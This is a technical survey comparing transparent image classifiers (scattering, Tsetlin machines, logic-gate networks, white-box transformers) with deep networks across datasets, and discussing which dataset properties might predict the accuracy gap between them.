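A scattering transform describes an image without using any training images. It uses wavelets, which are small striped filters whose values add up to zero. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) uses wavelets of four widths and eight angles. The transform slides each one across the image, takes the absolute values of the responses (or sets the negative ones to zero), and averages them over areas about 16 pixels wide.

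Without the absolute values, averaging would cancel nearly all of the wavelet responses. Suppose a wavelet's responses along a striped texture are 1, −1, 1, −1. Their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1. If the texture moves by one pixel, the responses become −1, 1, −1, 1, and this second average is still 1. Averaging also loses the locations of the strong responses, so the transform applies a second round of wavelets to the absolute values before averaging and keeps those results too. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, the output is about 300,000 numbers, twice the number of pixel values.

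Scattering works well on small images. According to Zarka and colleagues, it is nearly as accurate as a learned deep network on MNIST. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014), Oyallon and Mallat tested it on four sets of photographs with a Gaussian SVM, a nonlinear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the second round of wavelets raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.3%. Tracking how the responses change with angle and selecting the most useful features raised it to 82.3%.

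| Dataset | Scattering (%) | Supervised network (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 8.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 79.9 | 91.4 | 11.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.6 | 70.6 | 27.0 |

A linear SVM on raw pixels reached 17.3% on Caltech-101, compared with the 79.9% here, both with 30 training images per class. The gap didn't grow from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and Oyallon and Mallat suggest this may be because the network had only 500 training images per class on CIFAR-100. The gap more than doubled from Caltech-101 to Caltech-256, which has more classes and, they say, lacks a bias that helps classifiers on Caltech-101. Both Caltech networks also had the advantage of training on ImageNet first.

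On ImageNet itself, a linear classifier on scattering features does worse than one on patches. Zarka and colleagues then added learned parts one at a time:

| Model on ImageNet | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Scattering, multilayer classifier | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Scattering and learned dictionary, linear classifier | 51.6 | 73.7 |
| Scattering and learned dictionary, multilayer classifier | 59.2 | 81.0 |
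| AlexNet | 56.5 | 79.1 |

The multilayer classifier is a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units, like the final part of AlexNet. The dictionary is a list of 2,048 patterns of scattering values, which the model learns from the labels. At each place in the image, the model describes the scattering values *β* as a combination of a few patterns. If the columns of *D* are the patterns and *α* contains the amount of each, the model looks for the *α* that minimises

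½|*Dα* − *β*|² + *λ* × (sum of the amounts in *α*), with no amount below zero.

A larger *λ* makes more of the amounts zero. In the trained model, about 4% of them were above zero, which is roughly 80 patterns per place.

The learned dictionary adds 29 points of top-5 accuracy with a linear classifier and 16 with a multilayer one. Zarka and colleagues conclude that a fixed transform can handle shifts and small deformations, which account for most of the variation within classes on MNIST, but not the clutter and varied structures that dominate in ImageNet. They argue that removing clutter and varied structures without losing the differences between classes requires learning from labels.

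In one test that supports this directly, the researchers rebuilt the scattering signal from the combination of patterns, which reproduces only about half of its energy. The multilayer classifier reached 79.3% top-5 accuracy on this incomplete version, compared with 65.3% on the original, so the discarded half was mostly a hindrance. But they didn't vary the backgrounds or the shapes of the objects, so the test can't separate the effects of background clutter from those of variety within a class. The patch results also show that a model can improve on scattering by almost 10 points of top-5 accuracy without learning its features from labels.

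### Tsetlin machines

A Tsetlin machine classifies with logical rules called clauses. Each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "this pixel is bright and that one isn't". Every clause that matches votes for or against a class. *Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference* (2026) describes this voting and compares the method with others on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a convolutional Tsetlin machine, each clause checks a small patch and can match anywhere in the image.

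CIFAR-10 is difficult for Tsetlin machines. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) puts the accuracy of a single convolutional machine at 60% to 70% and reports 65% for its own, which has 2,000 clauses per class. The best result it cites is 82.8%, from several machines whose votes are added together. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) estimates 79% for a planned chip that would run such a combination. A search found no reported ImageNet accuracy for a Tsetlin machine.

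### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network consists entirely of gates such as AND and OR. Each gate has two inputs, chosen at random before training, and computes one of the 16 possible logical functions of them. Training needs quantities that can change gradually, so it replaces each function with a smooth version. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026), for example, AND becomes the product of the two inputs. During training, every gate uses a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, and afterwards it keeps only the one with the largest weight. The network predicts the class with the most active output gates.

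Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested these networks on a wide range of datasets in *From MNIST to ImageNet*. Their standard network has six layers of 64,000 gates. The ordinary network in the table has three hidden layers and no convolution, and received the same black-and-white or coarsely graded pixels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Logic gates | Convolutional logic gates | Ordinary network |
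|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.4 | 87.4 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.9 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5 | 31.0 | 22.8 |

Using gates instead of ordinary arithmetic barely reduces accuracy here. The lack of convolution reduces it much more, by 14 points on CIFAR-10, and the coarse pixels also reduce it. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard gate network scored 88.9% with the full grey values, before each gate was fixed to one function. The final version is less accurate than a linear SVM, which scores 83.9% with the full grey values.

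Brändle and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels a side. The gate network roughly kept up with an ordinary network without convolution for up to 100 classes, then fell behind. One likely reason is that the number of inputs a gate can depend on at most doubles with each layer, so after six layers an output gate depends on at most 64 of the 9,216 inputs. They left larger photographs for later because training takes so long. Other work is also still small in scale. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 because existing models already fitted CIFAR-10's training images perfectly.

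### White-box transformers

A vision transformer is a deep network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using the others. Researchers found the usual design largely by trial and error. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, instead derived a similar network, CRATE, from a single quantity that each layer is meant to reduce. In words, it is

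bits needed to encode the descriptions with a set of simple groups − bits needed without the groups + *λ* × number of non-zero values.

Reducing this quantity makes the descriptions compact within each group, spread out overall and mostly zero. One half of each layer makes the descriptions more compact, and the other half mainly sets values to zero. The network learns the groups from labelled images, the same way an ordinary transformer learns its weights.

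CRATE is the only family here with results near those of good networks on full-size ImageNet. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that CRATE scored 71.3% when trained on ImageNet alone. The paper's enlarged version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger photo collection. After further training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it scored 99.1% and 92.6% on them, respectively.

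More recent work has mostly tried to simplify the design. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) removes the second half of each layer and reports 71.7% on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for CRATE, both after extra pretraining. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, lost much less accuracy with a different derivation. With the same training, their network scored 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.2% and 63.6% for CRATE, and it has about a third fewer weights. They also pretrained it on ImageNet to test it on the two CIFAR datasets. A search found no MNIST results for white-box transformers.

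### The families side by side

The table gives top-1 test accuracy in per cent, and a dash means the search found no figure. The ImageNet patch result is for 128-pixel photographs. The last row repeats the reference networks from earlier comparisons, which for ImageNet is the best network Rohlfs tested.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, raw pixels | 92.9 | 37.5 | – | probably below 20 |
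| Logic gates | 97.8 | 50.9 | 22.5 | – |
| Convolutional logic gates | 99.0 | 65.2 | 31.0 | – |
| Single Tsetlin machine | – | 65 | – | – |
| Combined Tsetlin machines | – | 82.8 | – | – |
| Scattering, Gaussian SVM | – | 82.3 | 56.8 | – |
| Scattering, linear classifier | – | – | – | 26.1 |
| Patches, linear classifier | – | 86.9 | – | 36.0 |
| Scattering and learned dictionary, linear classifier | – | – | – | 51.6 |
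| White-box transformer | – | 89.2 | 63.6 | 71.3 |
| White-box transformer, extra pretraining | – | 99.1 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| Reference network | 99.87 | 93.3 | 71.4 | 79.3 |

No family has a figure in every column, so nobody can follow a single method from MNIST to ImageNet. The patch method covers the most informative step, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Its gap grows from 6 to 43 percentage points over that step, and its error ratio from 2.0 to 3.1, whereas the ratio for a linear classifier on raw pixels probably falls.

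On CIFAR-10, every model above 60% accuracy applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. The standard gate network doesn't, and it beats the raw-pixel classifier by only 13 points despite its 384,000 gates. On ImageNet, the patch and scattering methods also apply the same detectors everywhere, but they stay below 40% with a linear classifier, while the two models above 50% learn their features from labels.

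### Do these models still count as transparent?

Anyone can write these models down and check a single gate or clause, but hardly anyone could follow a whole model, because a decision depends on thousands of them. To label one CIFAR-10 image, the largest patch model compares 729 positions with at least 60,000 stored patches, which requires at least 43.7 million distance calculations. The Tsetlin machine that scored 65% has 20,000 clauses with up to 64 conditions each, for a total of up to 1.28 million conditions, which is about the length of the hyperblock model for MNIST.

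Many researchers who build these models regard them as transparent. The title of *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) uses the word. Yu and colleagues describe CRATE as "mathematically fully interpretable", and a follow-up with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), calls it "fully white-box". The argument is that every layer has a stated purpose, so researchers can measure whether it serves that purpose. In an ordinary network, they can usually measure only the final accuracy.

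*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), a study by other researchers, tracked the quantity that CRATE's layers are meant to reduce, using small versions of CRATE on the CIFAR datasets. Before training, the quantity fell through the first nine layers and then rose. As training went on, it increased at nearly every layer, so the network became better at classifying images while moving away from the goal that was supposed to explain its design. Yu and colleagues report that their networks do learn to optimise this quantity, so the question isn't settled. Still, a derivation alone doesn't guarantee that a trained network behaves as intended.

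Zarka and colleagues present their learned-dictionary network as a sequence of well-understood mathematical operations. Thiry worked on that paper too, but in the patch paper he and his colleagues list the same network among deep cascades that are "difficult to interpret". Both descriptions can be right, because the first is about the purpose of each operation and the second is about whether a person can understand the whole network.

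Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that standard convolutional networks and transformers can also be understood as step-by-step compression. If so, having such an explanation doesn't distinguish a transparent model from an opaque one, which makes the term "white-box" less useful.

None of the models that score above 60% on CIFAR-10 is transparent by the stricter of Lipton's definitions, which requires that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The patch method has the strongest case for being transparent by the looser definition, because anyone can look at a stored patch, and the classifier's weights show how much its presence in a region counts towards each class. By contrast, CRATE's largest original version has 77.6 million learned numbers, and knowing what a layer is for doesn't reveal what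 those numbers mean.

Zarka and colleagues measured how much accuracy their network loses by keeping to the mathematics. The network uses the dictionary *D* twice, once to compare the signal with the patterns and once to rebuild it. When they let training choose a separate matrix for the comparison, top-1 accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.8%, but the layers no longer computed the combination of patterns that the formula describes. They therefore kept the less accurate version. Yang and colleagues made a similar change to CRATE, using one dictionary to encode the signal and another to rebuild it, which raised accuracy by 2 points. They kept the change and maintain that the model is still mathematically interpretable.

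## Which dataset properties best predict the gap?

A search found no dataset property that reliably predicts the accuracy gap. The best-known candidate, intrinsic dimension, is similar for SVHN and MNIST, but a linear classifier's gap is about ten times as wide on SVHN. For now, the most promising way to predict the gap is to train a linear classifier and a very small network on the dataset and compare them. This takes little compute, but it doesn't explain the gap.

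### A hard dataset can have a narrow gap

Most published measures estimate how hard a dataset is for one kind of model, usually a deep network, but the gap can shrink while a dataset gets harder. If 5% of the test labels became wrong at random, a network with 99% accuracy would lose about 5 points and a linear classifier with 40% accuracy would lose about 2, so the gap would narrow by about 3 points.

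The standard datasets also rank differently by network error than by gap. From lowest to highest, the order is MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 by the reference networks' error rates, and MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN by the linear classifier's gap. SVHN is the second easiest of the four for a network but has the widest gap.

On these four datasets, the networks' error rates range only from 0.1% to 6.7%, while the linear classifier's range from 7% to 75%. To predict the gap, a measure therefore mainly has to predict the linear classifier's error rate, and researchers have rarely tested whether their measures do this.

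### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent variables needed to describe its images. One can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. If the images lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in *m* dimensions it is multiplied by 2ᵐ. When *m* is large, most neighbours are therefore near the outer edge, at almost the same distance from the point.

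Pope and colleagues used an estimator based on this idea. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from an image to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from *k* neighbours is

*m* = (*k* − 1) / [ln(*T*ₖ/*T*₁) + ln(*T*ₖ/*T*₂) + … + ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ₖ₋₁)]

With three neighbours at distances of 8, 9 and 10, the estimate is 2 / (0.223 + 0.105), or about 6. With distances of 9, 9.5 and 10, it is about 13. To get one number for a dataset, the researchers averaged 1/*m* over the images and took the reciprocal.

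The table gives their estimates for different values of *k*, along with the linear classifier's gap.

| Dataset | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | Linear gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 56 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | probably 60 to 80 |

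Ranking these five datasets by dimension gives the same order for every *k*, but that order doesn't match the order of their gaps. SVHN's dimension is only slightly higher than MNIST's and is lower than CIFAR-10's, yet its gap is the widest of the three. CIFAR-100 also has a lower dimension than CIFAR-10, but its gap is probably wider when both reference networks are modern. MNIST does have both the lowest dimension and the narrowest gap, and ImageNet, which has the highest dimension, may have the widest gap.

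ImageNet's estimated intrinsic dimension is higher partly because it has larger images and more classes. When Pope and colleagues shrank all images to 32×32 pixels and used random pairs of classes, ImageNet's estimates fell to between 15 and 22, compared with 11 to 18 for CIFAR-10.

The dimension estimates are also uncertain. Pope and colleagues checked the method on generated pictures of dogs, where they could limit the number of variables the generator used. With ten variables, the estimates settled near ten. But with 64 and 128 variables, the estimates were almost identical, between 20 and 32. Perhaps the generator doesn't turn the extra inputs into visible variety, or perhaps the method can't detect it with 10,000 pictures. When the researchers added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose but stayed below 200. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be well above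 43.

Other estimators change the order of the datasets. TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, gives 15 for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10, 9 for CIFAR-100 and 7 for SVHN. Pope and colleagues rejected it mainly because it was far off on the generated dog images, which is a good reason. Their other objection, that its results contradict intuition, is weaker, because choosing an estimator for giving the expected order makes that order less useful as evidence.

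Dimension predicts the gap poorly, probably for two reasons. It doesn't depend on the labels, so merging CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad ones wouldn't change it. It also counts every variable equally, regardless of how much harder it makes classification. Rotating MNIST's digits by random angles adds one variable and widened the linear classifier's gap by 33 points, while putting random noise behind the digits adds hundreds of variables and widened it by only 9. In the example of two lit pixels on a circular row, position is the only variable, yet no linear classifier can get more than 75% right.

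Dimension is a better guide to how many examples a deep network needs. In one controlled test, Pope and colleagues applied zero to four kinds of change (scaling, shifting, turning and shearing) to images of printed characters. As the estimated dimension rose from 1.8 to 6.1 (with *k* = 3), a ResNet-18 generally needed more training examples. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 had a similar effect. Pope and colleagues didn't train a transparent classifier on either set, so these tests don't measure the gap.

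### Scores that use the labels

A silhouette score measures how well a dataset's classes separate. For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the other images of its class and *b* its average distance to the images of the closest other class. The image's score is 1 − *a*/*b* if *a* is smaller and *b*/*a* − 1 if *b* is smaller. The dataset's score is the average of its images' scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

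*Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy* (Scheidegger, Istrate et al., 2018) compared such scores with the accuracy of a 20-layer network on 13 datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best version, which measured distance by comparing the structure of whole images instead of single pixels, accounted for 31% of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.31).

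They had much more success with what they call probe nets, tiny networks trained on the dataset itself. The standard one has three convolutional layers and about 11,000 weights for ten classes, and does a fiftieth as much arithmetic as the larger network. Across ten designs, the *R*² between the probe's accuracy and the larger network's was between 0.89 and 0.99. For the standard probe, it reached about 0.95 within a few passes through the training images, long before the probe finished training.

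Silhouette scores work better when the distances come from a good deep network. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) computed the scores from the features of 14 networks on satellite photographs. On four of the datasets, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with nearest neighbour's accuracy on the same features. The paper notes that this is expected, because both depend on the same distances. The number of classes was a poor guide to difficulty. The easiest dataset had 38 classes, but also the highest average silhouette.

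This suggests that the gap might track the difference between two silhouette scores, one computed from raw pixels and the other from a network's features. The first should indicate how well nearest neighbour will do on the pixels, and the second how well the network will do. A search found no test of this.

Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, use a similar comparison. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They train a small one for each class, using features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. An image's score is

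error of its own class's autoencoder / smallest error of any other class's autoencoder

A score above 1 means that another class's autoencoder rebuilds the image better. Across 19 datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the best published error rate. Leaving out a flower dataset raised the correlation to 0.78. The researchers suspect that this dataset was an outlier because their random sample differed from its original split. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so 0.64 is the safer figure.

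None of these correlations involves a transparent classifier that works on raw pixels. The closest model is a probe net without convolution, which predicted the larger network's accuracy less well than the convolutional probe nets did.

### Measures of linear separability

Linear separability seems a more natural predictor, since it directly concerns linear classifiers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, turn it from a yes-or-no question into a score. They consider every linear boundary that keeps all images of class *A* on one side and choose the one that lets in the fewest images of other classes. The score is

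1 − (number of other images let in) / (number of images in *A*)

If there are 6,000 images of 4s and the best boundary that includes them all also includes 1,200 images of 9s, the score is 0.8. The score is 1 when the classes are perfectly separable and never exceeds the best accuracy that a linear boundary can reach on those images. But one strangely written 4 among the 9s could lower the score a lot, because the boundary has to include it. With many classes, the score can fall far below zero. In Tiny ImageNet, each class has 500 training images and the other classes together have 99,500, so the minimum score is −198.

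Wei and colleagues used the score to study layers inside a deep network trained on Tiny ImageNet. After 20 passes through the training images, they could confirm that 177 of the 200 classes were perfectly separable in most layers. They didn't apply the score to raw pixels or compare it with accuracy across datasets. Hajnal tested raw pixels, but only on MNIST.

A separability score would probably be misleading on larger images. A linear boundary can generally separate the training images of any two full-size ImageNet classes perfectly, because each image has far more pixel values than the two classes have training images. Seven pairs of MNIST digits can't be separated perfectly, so the score would make ImageNet's pairs look easier for a linear classifier than MNIST's. A useful score would have to be measured on images not used to fit the boundary, which would make it close to an ordinary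 test accuracy.

### Predicting several classifiers at once

Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets*, come closer to predicting a difference in accuracy between classifiers, because they predict the accuracy of 15 classifiers on the same datasets. They computed 58 properties of each of 56 datasets, including silhouettes, entropy, the number of classes and the shape of a decision tree trained on the data. They kept the 38 properties most strongly correlated with accuracy, fitted a separate model for each classifier on 40 datasets, and tested them on the other 16.

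The predictions were off by an average of 5.2 percentage points for logistic regression, 2.4 for nearest neighbour and 13.3 for a five-layer network. Subtracting the logistic regression prediction from the network's would give a predicted gap that could be off by as much as 18.5 points on average. That is too imprecise to distinguish Fashion-MNIST's gap from MNIST's, though it could be used to distinguish either from CIFAR-10's.

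The accuracies also need checking. The average error in predicting accuracy was only 0.02 points for random forests and 0.01 for a similar method. Errors this small are plausible only if these classifiers score almost the same on every dataset, as they would if tested on their training images. The classifiers used features from an autoencoder instead of raw pixels, and none was a convolutional network, so the predicted differences are not the accuracy gap as defined here.

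Predictions of how the classifiers rank were 86% accurate when the classifiers were sorted into four groups with similar performance. Without the groups, accuracy was 40% with the selected properties and 50% with all the properties.

The table compares the measures that researchers have tested on many datasets.

| Measure | Source | Datasets | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Scheidegger and colleagues | 13 | accuracy of a 20-layer network | *R*² up to 0.31 |
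| Probe net | Scheidegger and colleagues | 13 | accuracy of a 20-layer network | *R*² of 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Autoencoder ratio | Marks and colleagues | 19 | logarithm of the best published error | *R*² of 0.41 |
| 38 selected properties | Nabizadeh Shahre Babak and colleagues | 56 | accuracy of each of 15 classifiers | average error of 0.01 to 13.3 points |

The probe nets were used to predict an easier target than the autoencoder ratio was, because Scheidegger and colleagues trained the probe and the larger network in the same way. The autoencoder ratio was used to predict the best published errors, which come from many different models and training methods.

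### How quickly errors fall with more data

A dataset may also be hard because extra training images help little. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) measured this for models that score an image by its similarity to stored training images, like the Gaussian SVM in the clutter experiments. The models had to separate odd from even digits on MNIST and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the error fell roughly in proportion to *n*^(−β), where *n* is the number of training images.

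The exponent β was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with either of two similarity formulas. Halving the error therefore takes about six times as many images on MNIST and about 1,000 times as many on CIFAR-10.

Spigler and colleagues relate how quickly error falls with more training images to the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour, which shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*) for *n* images in *d* dimensions. From that rate they estimate a dimension of 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, so halving the distance would take about 33,000 times as many images on MNIST and 34 billion times as many on CIFAR-10. The error falls much faster than the distance does, so the labels must follow a fairly smooth pattern.

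The exponents could help predict how the gap changes with more data. For deep networks on ImageNet, Spigler and colleagues cite exponents of 0.3 to 0.5. If a network had an exponent of 0.4 on CIFAR-10, training on ten times as many images would remove 60% of its errors but only 21% of the similarity-based model's. However, two datasets are too few to test whether the exponents predict how the gap varies from one dataset to another.

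### Where the useful variation lies

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, propose a property meant to predict a difference between models. They assume that the label depends on only *d*₀ of an image's *d* directions of variation, for example its broad shapes and not its fine detail. Let *r*² be the variance along a useful direction divided by the variance along a useless one. For similarity-based models, the number of examples needed depends on an effective dimension:

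*d*ₑ = the larger of *d*₀ and *d*/*r*²

Such a model needs roughly *d*ₑ² examples to learn a rule that involves products of pairs of values. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and 20 useful directions. If the useful directions vary 100 times as much as the others, *d*ₑ is 20 and 400 images are enough. If all directions vary equally, *d*ₑ is 784 and the model needs about 615,000. A network can learn which directions matter, so the useless ones affect it less.

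The researchers tested this by adding noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST's training and test images. On the original images, a network with one hidden layer was about as accurate as the similarity-based models. As the noise increased, the similarity-based models lost accuracy faster than the network did, so the gap grew.

This is good evidence because only one property changed. It also fits the result for digits on random noise, where the Gaussian SVM fell 8 points behind a deep network that it had matched on plain digits. But similarity-based models like this SVM aren't transparent, and the network had no convolution. The linear model was already behind on the original images.

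### The size and shape of a class

A different theory deals directly with linear classifiers. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) treat all possible images of an object as a single shape, called a manifold, in a space with one dimension per pixel. They ask how many objects a linear boundary can separate into two randomly chosen groups while keeping all images of each object on the same side.

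If each object has only one image, a linear boundary can usually separate the objects into two classes when there are at most twice as many objects as pixels per image. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends the counting argument behind such results to images that occupy only a few dimensions.

Now suppose each object's images extend without limit in *D* straight directions. The weights must ignore all of these directions, or some images would end up on the wrong side. This uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions and leaves *N* − *PD* for sorting the objects, so *P* can be at most 2(*N* − *PD*), which gives

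*P* = *N* / (*D* + ½)

With 3,072 pixel values, the limit is 6,144 objects if each has one image, but about 87 if each varies without bound in 35 directions. Real objects fall in between, depending on how far their images spread and in how many directions. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015), which presents an earlier version of the theory, reached the same conclusion for simpler shapes.

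This helps explain why intrinsic dimension is a poor predictor for linear classifiers. Movement traces a curve, which can spread across many of the straight directions that *D* counts. For example, a pair of lit pixels moving around a circular row of seven pixels has only one variable, its position, but its seven images spread out in six straight directions.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to ImageNet photographs by measuring capacity, the largest number of classes per dimension that a linear boundary can separate. Capacity in raw pixels was no higher than for images assigned to classes at random. It was about ten times as high in the last layers of trained networks, but networks with random weights hardly improved on the pixels.

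One study made controlled image sets by shifting or shearing single photographs by different amounts. As the images varied more, the ratio of the last layer's capacity to the pixels' capacity rose, reaching almost 100. This ratio is the published measure closest to the gap, because it compares raw pixels with network features as one property changes. The result supports the view that movement and distortion widen the gap.

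Capacity differs from accuracy because it describes random groupings of the objects, and the theory doesn't cover how well a boundary classifies new images. Each controlled set also came from a single photograph, so shape and background didn't vary. Computing the ratio for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 would show whether it tracks their accuracy gaps.

### Five datasets can't settle the question

Even a perfect rank correlation between a property and the gap would be weak evidence, because there are so few standard datasets. Five datasets can be ordered in 120 ways. A property unrelated to the gap has a 1 in 120 chance of giving the same order and a 1 in 120 chance of giving the exact reverse, so a perfect correlation has a two-sided *p*-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. So far, only four datasets have a measured gap for a linear classifier. With four, the *p*-value is 2/24, or 8%, which is above the usual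 5% threshold.

Testing many properties makes a chance match with the gap more likely. If 58 independent properties were all unrelated to the gap, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one ranked five datasets exactly by the size of their gaps, in ascending or descending order.

A low *p*-value also can't show which of several properties that rise together, if any, causes the gap. From MNIST to ImageNet, the images gain colour, pixels, clutter and movement, and the number of classes grows. If several of these properties put the datasets in the same order as the gap does, they all have the same perfect rank correlation with it and the same *p*-value.

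With only a dozen or so datasets, estimates of these correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for Marks and colleagues' correlation of 0.64 runs from 0.26 to 0.85. The best silhouette score's *R*² of 0.31 corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.85. These results don't show which measure is better, even if we ignore the differences between the two studies.

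### A factorial experiment

Researchers could separate the properties by building datasets in which they don't rise together. Suppose they rendered objects from 3D models and chose between two settings for each of four properties:

- objects centred and upright, or moved, resized and turned
- a plain background, or a photograph
- 10 classes, or 100
- 32×32 pixels, or 64×64

Using every combination gives 16 datasets. Researchers would train a linear classifier, a tree, nearest neighbour and a convolutional network on each dataset, tuning each separately. The effect of clutter is the average gap on the eight datasets with photographs behind the objects minus the average on the eight without. Each group of eight has the same mix of the other properties, so those properties can't cause the difference.

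The altered MNIST digits already form a small experiment of this kind, with two properties. The linear classifier's gap was 8.2 points on plain digits, 21.3 with photograph patches, 41.6 with rotation and 36.7 with both. The effects are:

- rotation: (41.6 − 8.2 + 36.7 − 21.3) / 2 = 24.4 points
- clutter: (21.3 − 8.2 + 36.7 − 41.6) / 2 = 4.1 points

Clutter widened the gap by 13 points on upright digits but narrowed it by 5 on rotated ones, because the network also struggled with the combination. The averages don't show this difference. With the network trained on extra rotated copies, the effects are 34 points for rotation and 7 for clutter. Comparing whole datasets can't reveal interactions like the one between clutter and rotation. Researchers should also report the results on the probit scale, since an interaction in percentage points may only mean that one of the models is close to 0%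 or 100% accuracy.

Adding classes changes either the total number of training images or the number per class. The experiment should therefore include one version that holds the total fixed and another that holds the number per class fixed, each with several random sets of classes.

Researchers could test the predictors fairly on the same 16 datasets, in which clutter, movement and the number of classes vary independently. They could compute the intrinsic dimension, silhouette score and capacity ratio of each dataset and see which measure best tracks the accuracy gap. They would then need to check the best predictor on real photographs, which differ from rendered objects in many other ways.

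### Is it circular to use a simple model as the predictor?

The cheapest predictor of a linear classifier's gap is its own error rate. If the network were perfect, the two would be equal. On the four datasets with a measured gap, the prediction is close:

| Dataset | Linear error (%) | Actual gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.1 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
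| SVHN | 75.3 | 73.0 |

The linear classifier's accuracy predicts the gap better than intrinsic dimension does, and it puts all four datasets in the right order. But it is circular as an explanation, because the gap is the deep model's accuracy minus the linear classifier's. Even if the two accuracies were uncorrelated and varied equally across datasets, the linear classifier's accuracy would have a correlation of −0.71 with the gap, so we would learn nothing about the datasets from finding such a correlation.

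The linear classifier's error is a useful forecast of the gap, even though the gap is calculated from it, because someone who has trained only a linear classifier doesn't yet know the deep network's accuracy. The forecast is too high by exactly the network's error rate, so it fails when the network also does badly. On rotated digits with photograph patches, the linear error was 68.6%, but the gap was only 36.7 percentage points because the network's error was 31.9%.

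A probe net could be used to estimate the full network's accuracy. After a few passes through the training images, it is less accurate than the full network, but a line fitted on datasets where both accuracies are known can convert its accuracy into an estimate of the full network's. Subtracting the linear classifier's accuracy from this estimate gives a forecast of the gap. A search found no study that has tried this. The forecast would be a useful baseline for the other measures, since a dataset property is worth computing for this purpose only if adding it makes the forecast more accurate on new datasets.
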